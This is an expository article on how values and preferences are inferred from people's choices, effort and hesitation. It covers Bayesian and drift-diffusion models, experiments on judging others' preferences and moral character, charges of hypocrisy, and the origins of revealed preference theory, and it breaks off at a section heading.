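# Inferring Values from Choices and Deliberation

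## What it means to infer values from choices

Inferring values from choices means working out what people care about from what they do, what they give up to do it, and how they resolve conflicts between the things they care about. Economists do it to study saving and spending, psychologists to link people's priorities to their behaviour, and philosophers to ask what a value is. Here, a *value* is something an agent treats as worth pursuing or protecting across many situations. The agent is usually a person, though people also make such inferences about governments and machines.

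### Maria's three evenings

A hypothetical example shows how values can be inferred from choices. Maria has promised to have dinner with a friend. An hour beforehand, her neighbour falls ill, and Maria breaks her promise so she can drive the neighbour to hospital. A month later, she has made a similar promise when her employer offers her 200 pounds to work overtime that evening. She declines and goes to dinner. Later, a client offers her a contract worth 5,000 pounds if she attends a meeting on the night of a third dinner. She goes to the meeting, uneasily, and apologises to her friend.

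An observer who wants to know what Maria values has to start by listing her options as she understood them. On the first evening she could drive the neighbour and miss dinner, or go to dinner and leave the neighbour to find other help. If an ambulance was two streets away but she didn't know about it, her driving is no evidence that she would rather drive than leave the job to the ambulance crew. The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman (2023) makes the general point in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* that people sometimes choose the option they like less because they wrongly believe the one they prefer is unavailable.

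The observer then assumes that Maria chose for reasons and took the option she ranked higher, rather than acting from habit or inattention. That assumption is often wrong. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) report figures from four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. Six months after joining the company, between 25% and 43% of new employees were in the plan when they had to sign up, compared with between 86% and 96% when they were enrolled automatically and could opt out. Employees' views about saving are unlikely to have differed that much with the enrollment method; many stayed with the default. Maria's evenings are better evidence, because each time someone offered her an alternative and she had to respond.

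Now the observer looks for a ranking that fits all three evenings. The drive to hospital puts helping above the promise. The refused overtime puts the promise above 200 pounds, and the contract puts it below 5,000. With *v* for how much something is worth to Maria:

*v*(help) > *v*(promise), and £200 < *v*(promise) < £5,000.

The last step is to predict what Maria will do in a new case. Suppose the neighbour needs another lift on an evening when Maria has no dinner planned but could earn 200 pounds in overtime. She ranks help above a promise and a promise above 200 pounds, so we would expect her to give up the overtime and drive. If she goes to work instead, the ranking was wrong or something has changed. In other cases, the ranking gives no prediction. If the overtime were worth 1,000 pounds, either choice would fit the ranking. And although the neighbour and the contract each beat a dinner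 promise, her choices so far don't show which of the two she ranks higher.

Even the successful prediction depends on assumptions beyond Maria's choices. It combines two comparisons, which works only if her rankings are transitive (if she ranks A above B and B above C, she ranks A above C). It also assumes that her priorities are stable from month to month and that one dinner promise is much like another. Hausman lists conditions like these among the axioms of the economists' model of choice, and grants that there are many counterexamples to them. In his example, whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on whether he has just eaten a large dinner, is on a diet, or is wearing a suit he would hate to drip on. Similarly, if Maria's second dinner was the friend's fiftieth birthday, the 200-pound floor holds for birthdays, and she might skip an ordinary dinner for 50 pounds.

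### Two other readings of the same acts

Suppose Maria's main fear is disapproval. She drove to the hospital because she could not face what her neighbour would think if she refused. She turned down the overtime because 200 pounds was not enough to make up for her friend's annoyance, though 5,000 pounds was. She apologised to limit the damage. This would explain everything she did, but it would mean that she values being well thought of and places no particular value on her neighbour's health or on keeping her word.

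We could also explain Maria's choices by changing our assumptions about her beliefs instead of her values. Perhaps she was confident that her friend would not mind a cancellation for a medical emergency or for a contract of that size, but would mind one for a bit of overtime. Then her choice of the contract doesn't show that a promise is worth less than 5,000 pounds to her when breaking it would hurt somebody, since she may never have faced that choice.

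For this reason, Hausman holds that nobody can infer preferences from choices without information about beliefs. The difficulty arises with real money too. Beshears and colleagues consider households that save little although health costs are set to rise steeply. These households may foresee the costs accurately but care little about the distant future, or they may care a great deal about it but underestimate the costs, and the savings rate would be the same in both cases.

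More evidence can separate the readings. It would help to know whether Maria responds to a call for help when nobody would ever know she had heard it, or whether she cancels after her friend has told her that it would hurt. Her unease is evidence as well. According to Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, valuing something usually involves dispositions to act in certain ways, to feel certain emotions, and to give the thing weight when deciding what to do. Philosophers can treat those dispositions as what valuing consists in, or as effects of an underlying mental state that represents the thing as valuable. On either view, Maria's unease is evidence that she values her promise, and it fits badly with the idea that she thought her friend would not mind. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that she fears disapproval, since a person with that fear would also be uneasy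 and would certainly apologise.

### The basic terms

A *preference* is an agent's ranking of one option over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to somebody and always compares one thing with another. Hausman adds that in economics preferences are *total*, meaning that they include everything the agent regards as relevant to the choice, including moral commitments. Maria's preference for the meeting over the third dinner therefore already takes the promise into account, so it would be a mistake to conclude that she gave the promise no weight.

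Values underlie preferences, and one value can shape many of them. In *Value Priorities and Behavior*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (1996) defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. This breadth distinguishes them from attitudes and norms, which usually concern specific actions, objects or situations (Schwartz, 2022). Maria's liking for one restaurant is an attitude, while her loyalty to her friends is a value if she shows it at work and at home as well as over dinner.

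A *principle* is a general statement of what to do, or of which value takes priority, in a kind of case, such as "Break a social engagement when someone needs urgent medical help." Inferring a principle from an act is as open to rival readings as inferring a value from one. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, the philosopher W. D. Ross discusses a case very close to Maria's. He grants that he would think himself justified in breaking a trivial promise to meet a friend if doing so would let him prevent a serious accident or help its victims. Supporters of the theory he is examining explain that verdict by a principle of bringing about the most good. Ross observes that in most ordinary cases the only reason people give themselves for keeping a promise is "I have promised." Both sides agree on what to do about the accident but disagree about whether promises figure in the principle at all.

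A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from what an agent chose among the available options. A *stated* preference or value is one that the agent reports when asked or when giving reasons. Maria states a value when she tells her friend that she hates letting people down, and she reveals a preference when she refuses the overtime. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since the HTA Glossary, which defines terms for people who assess health technologies, also counts preferences that people reveal when answering an investigator's questions as revealed preferences.

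A *value conflict* is a choice in which serving one value means giving up some of another. The standard example comes from Plato's *Republic*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* recounts, Socrates argues that it would be wrong to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who is out of his mind, even though repaying what one owes matters. Maria faces a value conflict on all three evenings.

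### Why conflicts are more informative than easy choices

If nothing competes with dinner on a fourth evening and Maria goes, the observer learns almost nothing, because she would have gone whether keeping the promise was worth 5 pounds to her or 50,000. An easy choice fits nearly every ranking, whereas each of the three earlier conflicts ruled some out. An offer of 1,000 pounds to skip dinner would narrow the range again, whether she accepted or refused.

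Schwartz gives a psychological reason for the same view. He suggests that values may play little part in behaviour except when they conflict. People can get by on habit and routine, and may never think about their values, until an action serves one cherished value but works against another. Then they start to use their values as guides. If he is right, the fourth dinner may have come from Maria's Thursday routine rather than from her values.

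He and two colleagues presented 90 students at the Hebrew University with a small conflict. The students first rated how important 56 values were to them as guiding principles. Each then chose one of three ways to divide money with an anonymous partner: 2.5 shekels for oneself and 2 for the partner, 3 and 1, or 2.5 and nothing. Choosing the first, cooperative split meant giving up half a shekel. Students who rated benevolence highly were more likely to choose it (a correlation of 0.38), and those who rated power highly were less likely to (−0.37). Together, the six types of value that the researchers had expected to matter accounted for 28% of the variation in who cooperated. Schwartz reasonably calls that very respectable for a single behaviour, but the 72% left to other things is a good reason not to infer a person's values from a single choice.

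Relying on conflicts is risky because people are also more likely to get hard choices wrong. Beshears and colleagues point out that complexity makes people put decisions off, steers them away from complicated options and adds noise to their final choices. Maria's contract is the most informative of her three choices if she understood what she was trading, but it may be the least reliable if she was flustered and had an hour to decide.

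### What Maria values, what she would value, and what is valuable

Even a complete and accurate ranking would show only what Maria values, not what she would value after reflection or what is in fact valuable.

Beshears and colleagues give a numerical example of how a person's choices can depart from their earlier plans. The person gives anything in the future half the weight of anything in the present. An investment takes 4 units of effort on the day and brings 6 units of benefit a little later. Well in advance, both are in the future and are halved, so the investment is worth 3 − 2 = 1 and the person plans to make it. On the day, the effort counts in full while the benefit is still halved, so the investment is worth 3 − 4 = −1 and the person backs out. These choices reveal two rankings that contradict each other. Nothing in the behaviour shows that the long-range plan is the reflective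 one, and the economists conclude that further assumptions have to come from somewhere else.

People can also value things they do not believe are valuable. *Valuing and Believing Valuable* (Kubala, 2017) gives the example of Rafael, who considers professional sport a waste of spectators' time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, he gets caught up in the matches. He is downcast when Germany loses the final and feels that his disappointment is entirely appropriate, but he still says that following football is not a worthy pursuit. The reverse is more familiar: someone can judge the Icelandic sagas valuable and have no interest in reading them. An observer who inferred Rafael's values from watching him in the pub would be right about what he values but wrong about what he thinks valuable, and would have learned nothing about whether football is worth anyone's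 time.

Some philosophers hold that what is valuable depends on what we would value in the right circumstances. David Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defines values as exactly the things we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. The definition leaves much unspecified, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Lewis also admits that his theory comes uncomfortably close to implying that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different.

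Facts about what Maria values do not by themselves establish what she should do. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume complained that writers on morals move from sentences with "is" to sentences with "ought" without explaining the change. He wrote that an "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", so anyone who derives it from an "is" must give a reason. "Maria values a promise at more than 200 pounds" and "Maria would, on reflection, have kept the third promise" are both claims about how things are, and neither is enough to establish that she ought to have kept the third promise. That takes a further premise, for instance that people ought to do what they would endorse on reflection, and observing more of her choices would not supply it.

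Beshears and colleagues note that economists assessing policies almost always assume that people's choices represent their true interests. The assumption is fairly harmless when a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. It is much less reliable when a worker puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares, because surveyed workers, on average, rate such shares as less risky than a diversified fund.

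There are four main views of what an observer has found when a ranking fits Maria well. On the first, values are patterns in choice, so her ranking summarises what she does and would do. On the second, her values are whatever makes the best overall sense of her as a person, including her words, feelings and beliefs as well as her acts. On the third, we start from considered judgements, which people reach with the facts in view and without haste, fear or personal stake, and look for the principles already implicit in them. On the fourth, held by some philosophers and psychologists, deliberation partly makes our values, so Maria may not have settled how much a promise was worth to her until the client named 5,000 pounds and she had to decide.

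## How people read one another's values in everyday life

So far the observer has used each of Maria's choices to rule rankings in or out. That is too strict for real people, who get tired, misjudge how their evenings will go and sometimes take the option they like less. Psychologists who study how people read one another use a method that allows for this. They start with a *choice model*, a description of how a person's values and beliefs lead to choices, and use it to work backwards from the choices to the values that probably produced them.

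### Running a choice model backwards

The choice model in most of this research is the softmax rule, which economists call the logit model. Each option has a utility, a number for how much the person wants it, and the probability of choosing an option rises with the exponential of its utility. With two options, *a* and *b*:

P(*a*) = exp(U(*a*)) / [exp(U(*a*)) + exp(U(*b*))].

Suppose promises matter to Maria, so that keeping one has a utility of 3 and working overtime has a utility of 1. She then keeps her promise with probability e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 0.88. If promises matter little to her and the utilities are reversed, the probability is about 0.12. In both cases she usually does what she prefers, but not always.

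Bayes' rule turns this around. It multiplies how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand by how probable the hypothesis made the observed choice, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the observer starts at even odds and Maria keeps her promise, the probability that promises matter to her is

(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88.

A second kept promise raises the observer's probability to 0.98. If she breaks the second promise instead, the two observations cancel and the observer is back at even odds.

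The observer's conclusion depends on their initial belief. A cynic who gives Maria only a 10% chance of caring about promises reaches 45% after she keeps one promise and 86% after she keeps two, so two people can watch the same evenings, reason correctly and still disagree about her. The conclusion also depends on Maria's alternative. If her only other option is a dreary evening with a utility of −3, she almost certainly goes to dinner whether or not she cares about promises, so her going moves the observer from 50% to just over 50%. Finally, the conclusion depends on how erratic the observer thinks she is. Some versions of the rule divide every utility by a number that represents noise. With that number set at 4, one kept promise moves the observer from 50% to only 62%.

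### Inferences from what people choose

Few people do this arithmetic in their heads, but their judgements can still match its results. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) tested whether those judgements do match. Their opening example is Alice, who orders a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich. If no other box had eggplant, she probably likes eggplant. But if hers was also the only box with a cookie, she may have put up with the eggplant to get the cookie.

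For the main experiment, the psychologists drew up 47 choices of this kind and printed each on a card. Each card showed one to five bags of candy and marked the one somebody had picked, which always contained candy X. Forty-three students sorted the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for X. Someone who takes a bag with X alone over a bag of four other candies must like X a great deal, while someone who takes X and three other candies over a single candy may just want more candy. Another 42 students sorted the same cards with electric shocks in place of candies, judging how well the person tolerated shock X.

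A softmax model, used in reverse to infer preferences from choices, put the candy cards in almost the same order as the students did (a rank correlation of 0.98) and the shocks in a similar order (0.90). The psychologists had not tuned the model to the students' answers.

They also tried using only part of the Bayesian calculation. One simplified model used the probability of the choice if X were the person's favourite, but ignored its probability otherwise. Its ranking of the candy cards correlated negatively with the students' (−0.51). If a card shows only one bag, a person who loves X is certain to take it, but so is everyone else, so the choice is no evidence that X is the favourite. The students evidently allowed for this. People fail to do so when they conclude that a friend is loyal because she came to the party, as a loyal friend would, without considering whether she would have come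 anyway.

A rival theory holds that observers use a checklist, noting for instance how many items the person gave up or whether X was in every bag. Jern and colleagues built a ten-item checklist, fitted it to some of the candy cards and tested it on others. Its average correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.98 for the choice model. The results with shocks were less clear, since for 21 of the 39 participants in that analysis, a single checklist item predicted their order better than the choice model did. Some people apparently use shortcuts when every option is unpleasant.

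In another experiment, 30 people compared pairs of choosers and judged that someone who had picked X several times liked it more than someone who had picked it once from the same options. If people always took what they liked best, the repeated picks would not be evidence of a stronger preference, because the first pick would determine the rest. Observers seem to expect other people's choices to be somewhat noisy, as they are under the softmax rule.

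The rule has a known flaw, which the psychologists illustrate with a commuter who drives to work when she could take a red bus. If she still drives when a blue bus that differs only in color is also available, the model's estimate of how much she likes her car rises, although she has turned down nothing new. Liking a candy is also not quite the same as having a value. The students inferred preferences between items on a card, and nobody asked them what the chooser would pursue or protect in other parts of life.

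### Inferences from what people give up

The candies were all equally easy to take, but in ordinary life some options take more effort than others, and people seem to allow for this from an early age. In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) propose that even young children assume others act to get the most reward for the least cost. An action's utility is its reward minus its cost, so an observer who knows either the reward or the cost can work out something about the other. The psychologists present this as a theory of what people believe about each other, and accept that it often fails as a theory of what people do.

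In one experiment, five-year-olds watched a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were the same distance away, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were nearer. The children said that the puppet preferred crackers, even though it had chosen each snack once. In another experiment, one puppet liked crackers more than cookies and a second liked them equally. The crackers were on a high box and the cookies on a low one, and both puppets took cookies. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children picked the one that preferred crackers, though neither had tried to climb.

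The same reasoning affects whom children think is nice. Two-year-olds watched one puppet make a toy play music on the first try and another take several tries. They initially thought the skilled puppet was nicer. After both puppets refused to help a parent with the toy, they thought the less skilled one was nicer. Helping would have taken the skilled puppet almost no effort, so its refusal was harder to excuse.

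Doing something difficult for others reveals more about a person's values than doing something easy, but a refusal reveals more when the act would have been easy. Driving a neighbour to hospital at three in the morning takes a strong motive, whereas almost any motive will get someone to hold a door. Someone who won't hold the door probably doesn't care about the person behind them, but someone who won't lend their car for a month might still care a good deal.

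### What hesitation adds

If Maria refused the 200 pounds at once, most people would conclude that the promise mattered far more to her than the money, but if she took an hour, they would suspect that the decision was close. Her refusal alone doesn't show whether she found the decision easy.

Psychologists often describe such decisions with the *drift diffusion model*. A person choosing between *a* and *b* gathers evidence about which is better, moment by moment and with a good deal of noise. The running total *x* starts at zero and changes according to

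d*x* = μ d*t* + σ d*W*, with μ = β(U(*a*) − U(*b*)).

Here μ is the drift, the average speed at which evidence builds up, and is proportional to the difference between the two utilities. σ d*W* is random noise, and β is the person's sensitivity to differences in value. When *x* reaches a threshold θ the person takes *a*, and when it reaches −θ the person takes *b*. A cautious person has a high threshold and needs more evidence before acting.

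The softmax rule follows from the model, which gives the probability of choosing *a* as 1/(1 + exp(−2μθ/σ²)). With β and σ both equal to 1 and a threshold of 0.5, a utility difference of 2 leads to the better option 88% of the time, as it did for Maria. The average decision time is (θ/μ) tanh(μθ/σ²), which is about 0.19 units for that difference and 0.25 for someone who is indifferent. For a more careful person with twice the threshold, the times are about 0.48 and 1. A strong preference shortens the careful person's decision by about half and the hasty person's by only about a quarter, so a quick answer from a careful person is better evidence of a strong preference.

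Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021), in *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*, also used this model in reverse, to infer preferences from choices and how long they take. In their example, a friend is offered a movie or a hike and immediately picks the movie. When offered a movie or a museum, she pauses for a long time before picking the movie again. Most of us would guess that she prefers museums to hiking, though she has never compared the two. Under the model, the long pause means that the museum was close to the movie in utility, and the quick answer means that the hike was not.

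In one experiment, 415 people watched videos of someone taking 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds to choose between two bowls, and rated how strongly the person preferred the chosen item. Each extra second lowered the rating by almost 3 points on a scale from 0 to 50. About one participant in ten ignored the time taken and always gave the maximum rating.

In the second experiment, 478 people faced the friend's problem. They saw someone choose A over B in 3 seconds and A over C in 9, then predicted that person's choice between B and C. On a scale where 50 meant B and C were equally likely and 100 meant C was very likely, the average answer was 58. When the person had instead chosen B and C over A, one quickly and the other slowly, participants leaned further towards the quick choice, at about 65. They were most confident, at 72 to 75, when the choices alone were enough to determine the preference. People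 therefore do infer preferences from decision times, but only tentatively. The model had wrongly predicted equal confidence in the two cases that depended on time.

The psychologists then told participants whether the chooser was feeling cautious or careless. In all three versions of this test, participants inferred a stronger preference from a cautious person's choice. The model also predicts that people should give more weight to the speed of a choice when the chooser is cautious. This effect was weak and appeared in only one version, the one in which just a quarter of participants reliably registered that the careless chooser was careless, so it provides little support for the prediction.

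Hesitation can be a sign that a person only weakly prefers the option they choose. In *Revealed strength of preference*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) found that people making decisions about risk, delayed payments and sharing money took longest when the two options were about equally attractive to them. People were also more likely to reverse a slow decision when they faced the same problem again. Suppose Anne and Bob both turn down 25 dollars today for 40 dollars in two weeks, Anne in 5 seconds and Bob in 10. Anne is probably more patient, but the comparison may mislead, because she might decide everything by rule of thumb while Bob likes to deliberate.

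We can learn about people's preferences from their response times even when we can't see their choices. If we know only that Anne took 5 seconds, we can't tell which option she chose. But if we raise the delayed payment to 50 dollars and she answers faster, she was already leaning towards waiting. If she answers more slowly, she was leaning towards the cash. In practice we need more than two questions, because many other things affect how fast people answer.

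Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024), in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, tested whether ordinary observers can do this. They recorded 16 people, the "dictators", choosing among ways to divide points between themselves and somebody else. Then 46 observers watched 12 decisions by each dictator and estimated the division that dictator liked best. The observers always saw the options, and depending on the dictator they also saw the choices, the decision times, both or neither.

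| What observers saw besides the options | Correlation of their final estimate with the dictator's true preference |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.13 (not statistically significant) |
| Decision times | 0.41 |
| Choices | 0.84 |
| Choices and times | 0.84 |

Observers could tell selfish dictators from generous ones by decision speed alone, though not very well, and speed added nothing once they knew the choices. Their accuracy from speed alone was limited partly because they missed information in the decision times. When the researchers fitted a drift diffusion model to the times from all of a dictator's decisions, its estimates correlated at 0.83 with estimates from the choices. An ideal Bayesian observer would also have learned more from the times than the observers did.

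These results are consistent with the movie and museum examples if people use hesitation mainly when they can't infer the answer from choices alone. Gates and colleagues designed their key cases so that the choices were not enough. In Bavard and colleagues' study, twelve choices between divisions of points probably were enough, although the researchers leave open other explanations, such as noise in the dictators' behaviour that no observer could have predicted.

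### Judging character

People also judge moral character from what someone chooses and how quickly they choose it. In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012) had 119 people read about Justin and Nate, who each find a wallet full of cash in a car park. Justin decides what to do quickly, and Nate decides only after long deliberation. Participants thought Justin had the better character when both men handed the wallet in, and the worse character when both drove off with the money.

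In their second experiment, 553 students read about Pamela, who is struggling to support two children and works for a rich man who takes an unsettling interest in her son. He offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt the boy. The students read that she accepted or refused after either 3 seconds or 3 days. They condemned a quick acceptance more than a slow one, but admired a quick refusal only slightly more than a slow one. That second difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), so the evidence that speed affects moral judgments is stronger for bad acts than for good ones.

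Participants' other answers suggest that they took speed as a sign of certainty, and certainty as a sign that one motive far outweighed the other. Pamela's quick refusal made her wish to protect her children look much stronger than her wish for money. When she thought for three days instead, the gap looked smaller. This reasoning applies the drift diffusion model's logic to motives, and it has the same weakness. Nate may deliberate for a long time about everything. If so, his delay over the wallet is weak evidence about his honesty, but participants had no way of knowing whether he does.

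Observers also draw conclusions from the principles people apply. In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) studied trust in people who give different answers to moral dilemmas, such as whether to kill one innocent person to save five. Participants trusted those who refused on principle (a deontological answer) more than those who would kill because it saves more lives (a consequentialist answer). FORRT's online atlas of replications has an entry with the same title, which lists one replication, by Bostyn and Roets in 2017, and records it as successful. They too found that people trusted deontologists more in games where cooperating is risky.

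It is less clear what observers think they have learned. In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked Molly Crockett whether people like deontologists as such or simply like trustworthy people. She replied that we can't observe another person's thoughts directly, so we infer how trustworthy they will be from their judgements and decisions. Pizarro's explanation, in a Newswise press release, is that rules against harming people stress respect for what others want, which is what we look for in a friend or partner.

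In both explanations, people take a refusal to kill as evidence of some other trait, and that evidence can mislead. A person might refuse to push anybody off a bridge out of squeamishness and still cheat at cards. Everett and colleagues (2018) add in *The costs of being consequentialist* that consequentialism also requires treating everyone's well-being as equally important. Someone who would sacrifice one stranger to save five may also give a great deal to strangers, but a dilemma about killing reveals only the willingness to sacrifice.

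### Projection and the overlooked situation

Observers tend to read their own preferences into other people. Bavard and colleagues measured this by having observers play the dictator game before they watched others play. When observers saw only the options, their own preferences correlated at 0.56 with their average estimates of the dictators' preferences. The correlation fell to 0.48 when they saw decision times, 0.31 when they saw choices, and 0.27 when they saw both, where it was no longer statistically significant.

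When observers know nothing else about someone, it is reasonable for them to start from their own preferences, because people do resemble one another to some extent. In Bayesian terms, the observer's own preference sets the starting odds. Relying on it becomes an error when the observer continues to do so despite better evidence. Going by the figures, seeing someone's choices seems to reduce this reliance much more than seeing them hesitate. But the figures come from a neutral setting with points at stake, and observers may find it harder to set aside their own preferences in politics. Jern and colleagues mention research by Orhun and Urminsky in which people's own attitudes to political candidates influenced their judgements of how other voters felt about the same candidates, even voters who had chosen differently.

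The other common error is to attribute a choice to someone's values when their situation would explain it just as well. Suppose Maria skips dinner to work overtime, and her friend knows about the 200 pounds but not that her employer has threatened to sack her. Using the earlier numbers, the friend's confidence that promises matter to Maria drops from 50% to 12%. The friend has reasoned correctly, but without knowing about the threat. If keeping her job adds 4 to the utility of working, even a Maria who cares about promises would go to work 88% of the time, and a friend who knew about the threat would lower the estimate only to 47%.

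Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that when someone fails to do us a small favour, we may be too quick to conclude that they don't care. If a brother never phones home, for example, we may assume that phoning is as easy for him as it is for us, when every call he makes ends in a quarrel about money. Or he may mean to phone every Sunday but be bad at planning. The researchers have not tested this conjecture.

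### "You say you value honesty, but you lied"

People also use these inferences against each other. For example, Daniel often says how much he values honesty. When his colleague Priya hears him tell his aunt that he loves the jumper she knitted, which he plainly hates, Priya accuses him of not valuing honesty at all.

Her argument has three claims: Daniel values honesty, someone who values honesty would not have told that lie, and Daniel told it. They can't all be true, and nobody disputes that he told the lie, so one of the first two must be false. Priya rejects the first, but Daniel can reject the second instead, and the argument doesn't show which of them is right.

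The second claim rarely holds without exception anyway. Under the softmax rule, someone who cares about promises still breaks one in eight when the alternative is as tempting as Maria's overtime. A single breach is therefore evidence about what a person values, but far from proof.

Calling Daniel a hypocrite goes further than calling him inconsistent, because it implies that he says he values honesty in order to get credit for it. His lie to his aunt isn't enough to show that. Priya would need other evidence, such as Daniel praising honesty only when his manager is in the room. He may also sincerely believe he values honesty and be wrong, since people are often mistaken about their own reasons.

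Neither charge affects whether honesty is worth valuing. A doctor who smokes may be weak or insincere, but smoking is just as dangerous as she tells her patients. Her smoking matters only if the patients were relying on her word, and then only because it raises doubt about whether she believes it.

Daniel could reply in several ways, and each reply commits him to something Priya can check. He might say that his lie about the jumper differs in a relevant way from the lies he objects to, because his aunt wasn't relying on his opinion for anything. Then his principle is narrower than "don't lie", and it has to apply to other people too. If he is furious to learn that his friends lied about liking his cooking, he has made an exception only for himself.

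Suppose he also told a colleague that he had no idea why a friend was off work, when the friend had told him about her illness in confidence. He can appeal to a competing value, admitting that honesty was at stake but saying that loyalty outweighed it. This reply commits him to more than the first, since he now has to accept that loyalty ranks above honesty, at least in cases like this one. We would expect him to feel some discomfort about the lie and to have looked for a way of keeping the secret without lying. We would also expect him to tell the truth when lying would serve only his own convenience.

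Daniel also once told his manager that a report was finished when it wasn't. He has no principle or competing value that he would defend as a reason. He was frightened, and he says he knew at the time that it was wrong. Philosophers call this weakness of will, which means acting against one's own judgement about what is best. This explanation is the easiest to abuse, because it could excuse anything, but we can check it against later behaviour. A weak-willed person regrets the act, often admits it later, and takes steps to avoid repeating it, perhaps by telling the manager every Monday how far the report has got. If Daniel does none of that, his regret is hard to believe.

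Repetition makes the excuse less plausible. If a person who cares about promises breaks each one with probability 0.12, the chance of breaking five in a row is about 1 in 40,000, whereas someone who doesn't care would break all five about half the time. But this calculation assumes the lapses are independent, and often they aren't. A smoker who has wanted to quit for years lights up every day because of a single addiction, so the thousandth cigarette adds almost nothing to what the first hundred revealed about how much she values her health.

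Someone accused of inconsistency who has no good reply can become consistent in two ways. A person who claims to love animals but eats bacon every morning could give up the bacon or stop claiming to love animals. The accuser usually hopes for the first, but pointing out the inconsistency doesn't rule out the second. The accuser needs a separate argument about how people ought to treat pigs to do that.

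## The view that values are patterns in choice

When Priya accused Daniel of not valuing honesty, they both assumed that he has values that underlie his behaviour, which a lie might or might not reveal. Revealed preference theory, which is popular among economists, does not make that assumption. On this view, saying that Maria prefers keeping a promise to earning 200 pounds means that she keeps it, or would keep it, when she could have the money instead. Her preference is a pattern in her choices, and no feeling or judgement has to underlie it.

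Economists devised revealed preference theory to describe what people buy, so it is about preferences rather than values, but it is easy to extend. If a value is something Maria treats as worth protecting across many situations, a revealed preference theorist can read "treats" as "chooses". Her loyalty is then a pattern in her choices that is broader than any single preference.

### The case for the view

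Observers can agree that Maria turned down the overtime even if they disagree about how she feels about her friend. She gave up 200 pounds by turning it down, whereas she could have told her friend that promises are sacred without giving up anything. A claim about what she chooses can also turn out to be false, because she might accept the next offer. Someone who says that Maria values loyalty deep down, whatever she does, has made no prediction that anyone could check.

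Defenders of the view can accept that people have minds. The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, bases the case for the view on what economists gain by leaving the mind out of their models. People choose from habit, impulse, a sense of duty or careful calculation, and psychologists disagree about how these work. A theory of patterns in choice covers them all, provided that people respond consistently to what they believe about their options. Researchers have also applied it to rats and pigeons. If a preference had to be a conclusion reached by weighing the options, the theory wouldn't apply to pigeons or to people who buy the same bread each week without thinking about it.

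An obvious objection is that such preferences explain nothing. "Maria kept the promise because she preferred to" would mean only that she kept it because that is what she chooses. Thoma quotes the economist Ian Little's 1949 reply: "The terrain of England really is explained by a map of England." Mapmakers work only from the terrain, but the map still shows how one valley connects to the next. Vredenburgh's *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2019) similarly argues that a preference explains a choice by showing how that choice fits with many others.

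*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) distinguishes several meanings of "revealed preference theory". Some people mean a research programme that works out preferences from data on choices. Others mean a rule that economists should use no other evidence. The claim at issue here is that preferences in economics simply are patterns in choice. This claim covers only the economic sense of "preference", so an economist who accepts it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine to white and be talking about her state of mind.

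### From Samuelson to Afriat

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to rid economics of what he called "the last vestiges of utility analysis". Economists had no accepted way to measure utility, and he wanted a theory of demand based on observable purchases. He replaced utility with a consistency condition, now known as the *weak axiom of revealed preference*: if someone takes *x* when they could have had *y*, they never take *y* when they could have had *x*.

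For purchases, prices determine what else a person could have bought. The cost of basket *x* at prices *p* is *p*·*x*. If Maria buys *x* at prices *p*, and *p*·*y* ≤ *p*·*x*, she could have afforded basket *y*. The axiom then requires that whenever she buys *y* at other prices *q*, she cannot afford *x*, meaning *q*·*x* > *q*·*y*.

Suppose she buys only rice and beans, and the prices change from one week to the next.

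| | Cost of 1 rice and 2 beans | Cost of 2 rice and 1 beans | Maria buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: rice £1, beans £2 | £5 | £4 | 1 rice and 2 beans |
| Week 2: rice £2, beans £1 | £4 | £5 | 2 rice and 1 beans |

In week 1 she bought the bean-heavy basket when she could have had the rice-heavy one and a pound left over, which implies that she ranked the bean-heavy basket higher. In week 2 she bought the rice-heavy basket when she could have had the bean-heavy one and a pound left over. No single ranking fits both weeks. Economists often measure the size of a violation by how much spending they would have to treat as wasted to make the choices consistent. Here it is about a fifth, since each week the basket she passed up cost 80% of what she spent. A small violation may be noise of the kind the softmax rule allows for.

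The weak axiom compares options two at a time, so it can miss a longer cycle. Suppose Maria picks dinner over the cinema, the cinema over a concert, and the concert over dinner. She has never reversed a choice between the same two options, yet no ranking fits her choices. Offering her all three at once would expose the cycle, because whichever she took, she would have rejected it earlier in favour of something still on offer. When an observer has seen her choose from every menu of two or three options, her choices satisfy the weak axiom if and only if some complete and transitive ranking puts the chosen options at the top, a result Schenone (2023) calls foundational.

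Shoppers never face every such menu. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker therefore strengthened the axiom to rule out circles of any length, and showed that the stronger version has exactly the same implications for demand as utility theory. As Beck tells it, a programme that set out to eliminate utility produced tools for calculating it. Samuelson himself may never have been strongly committed to eliminating utility. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, finds that by about the middle of 1938 he was advocating ordinal utility, in which the numbers represent only the order of a person's preferences.

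### What Afriat's theorem does and does not license

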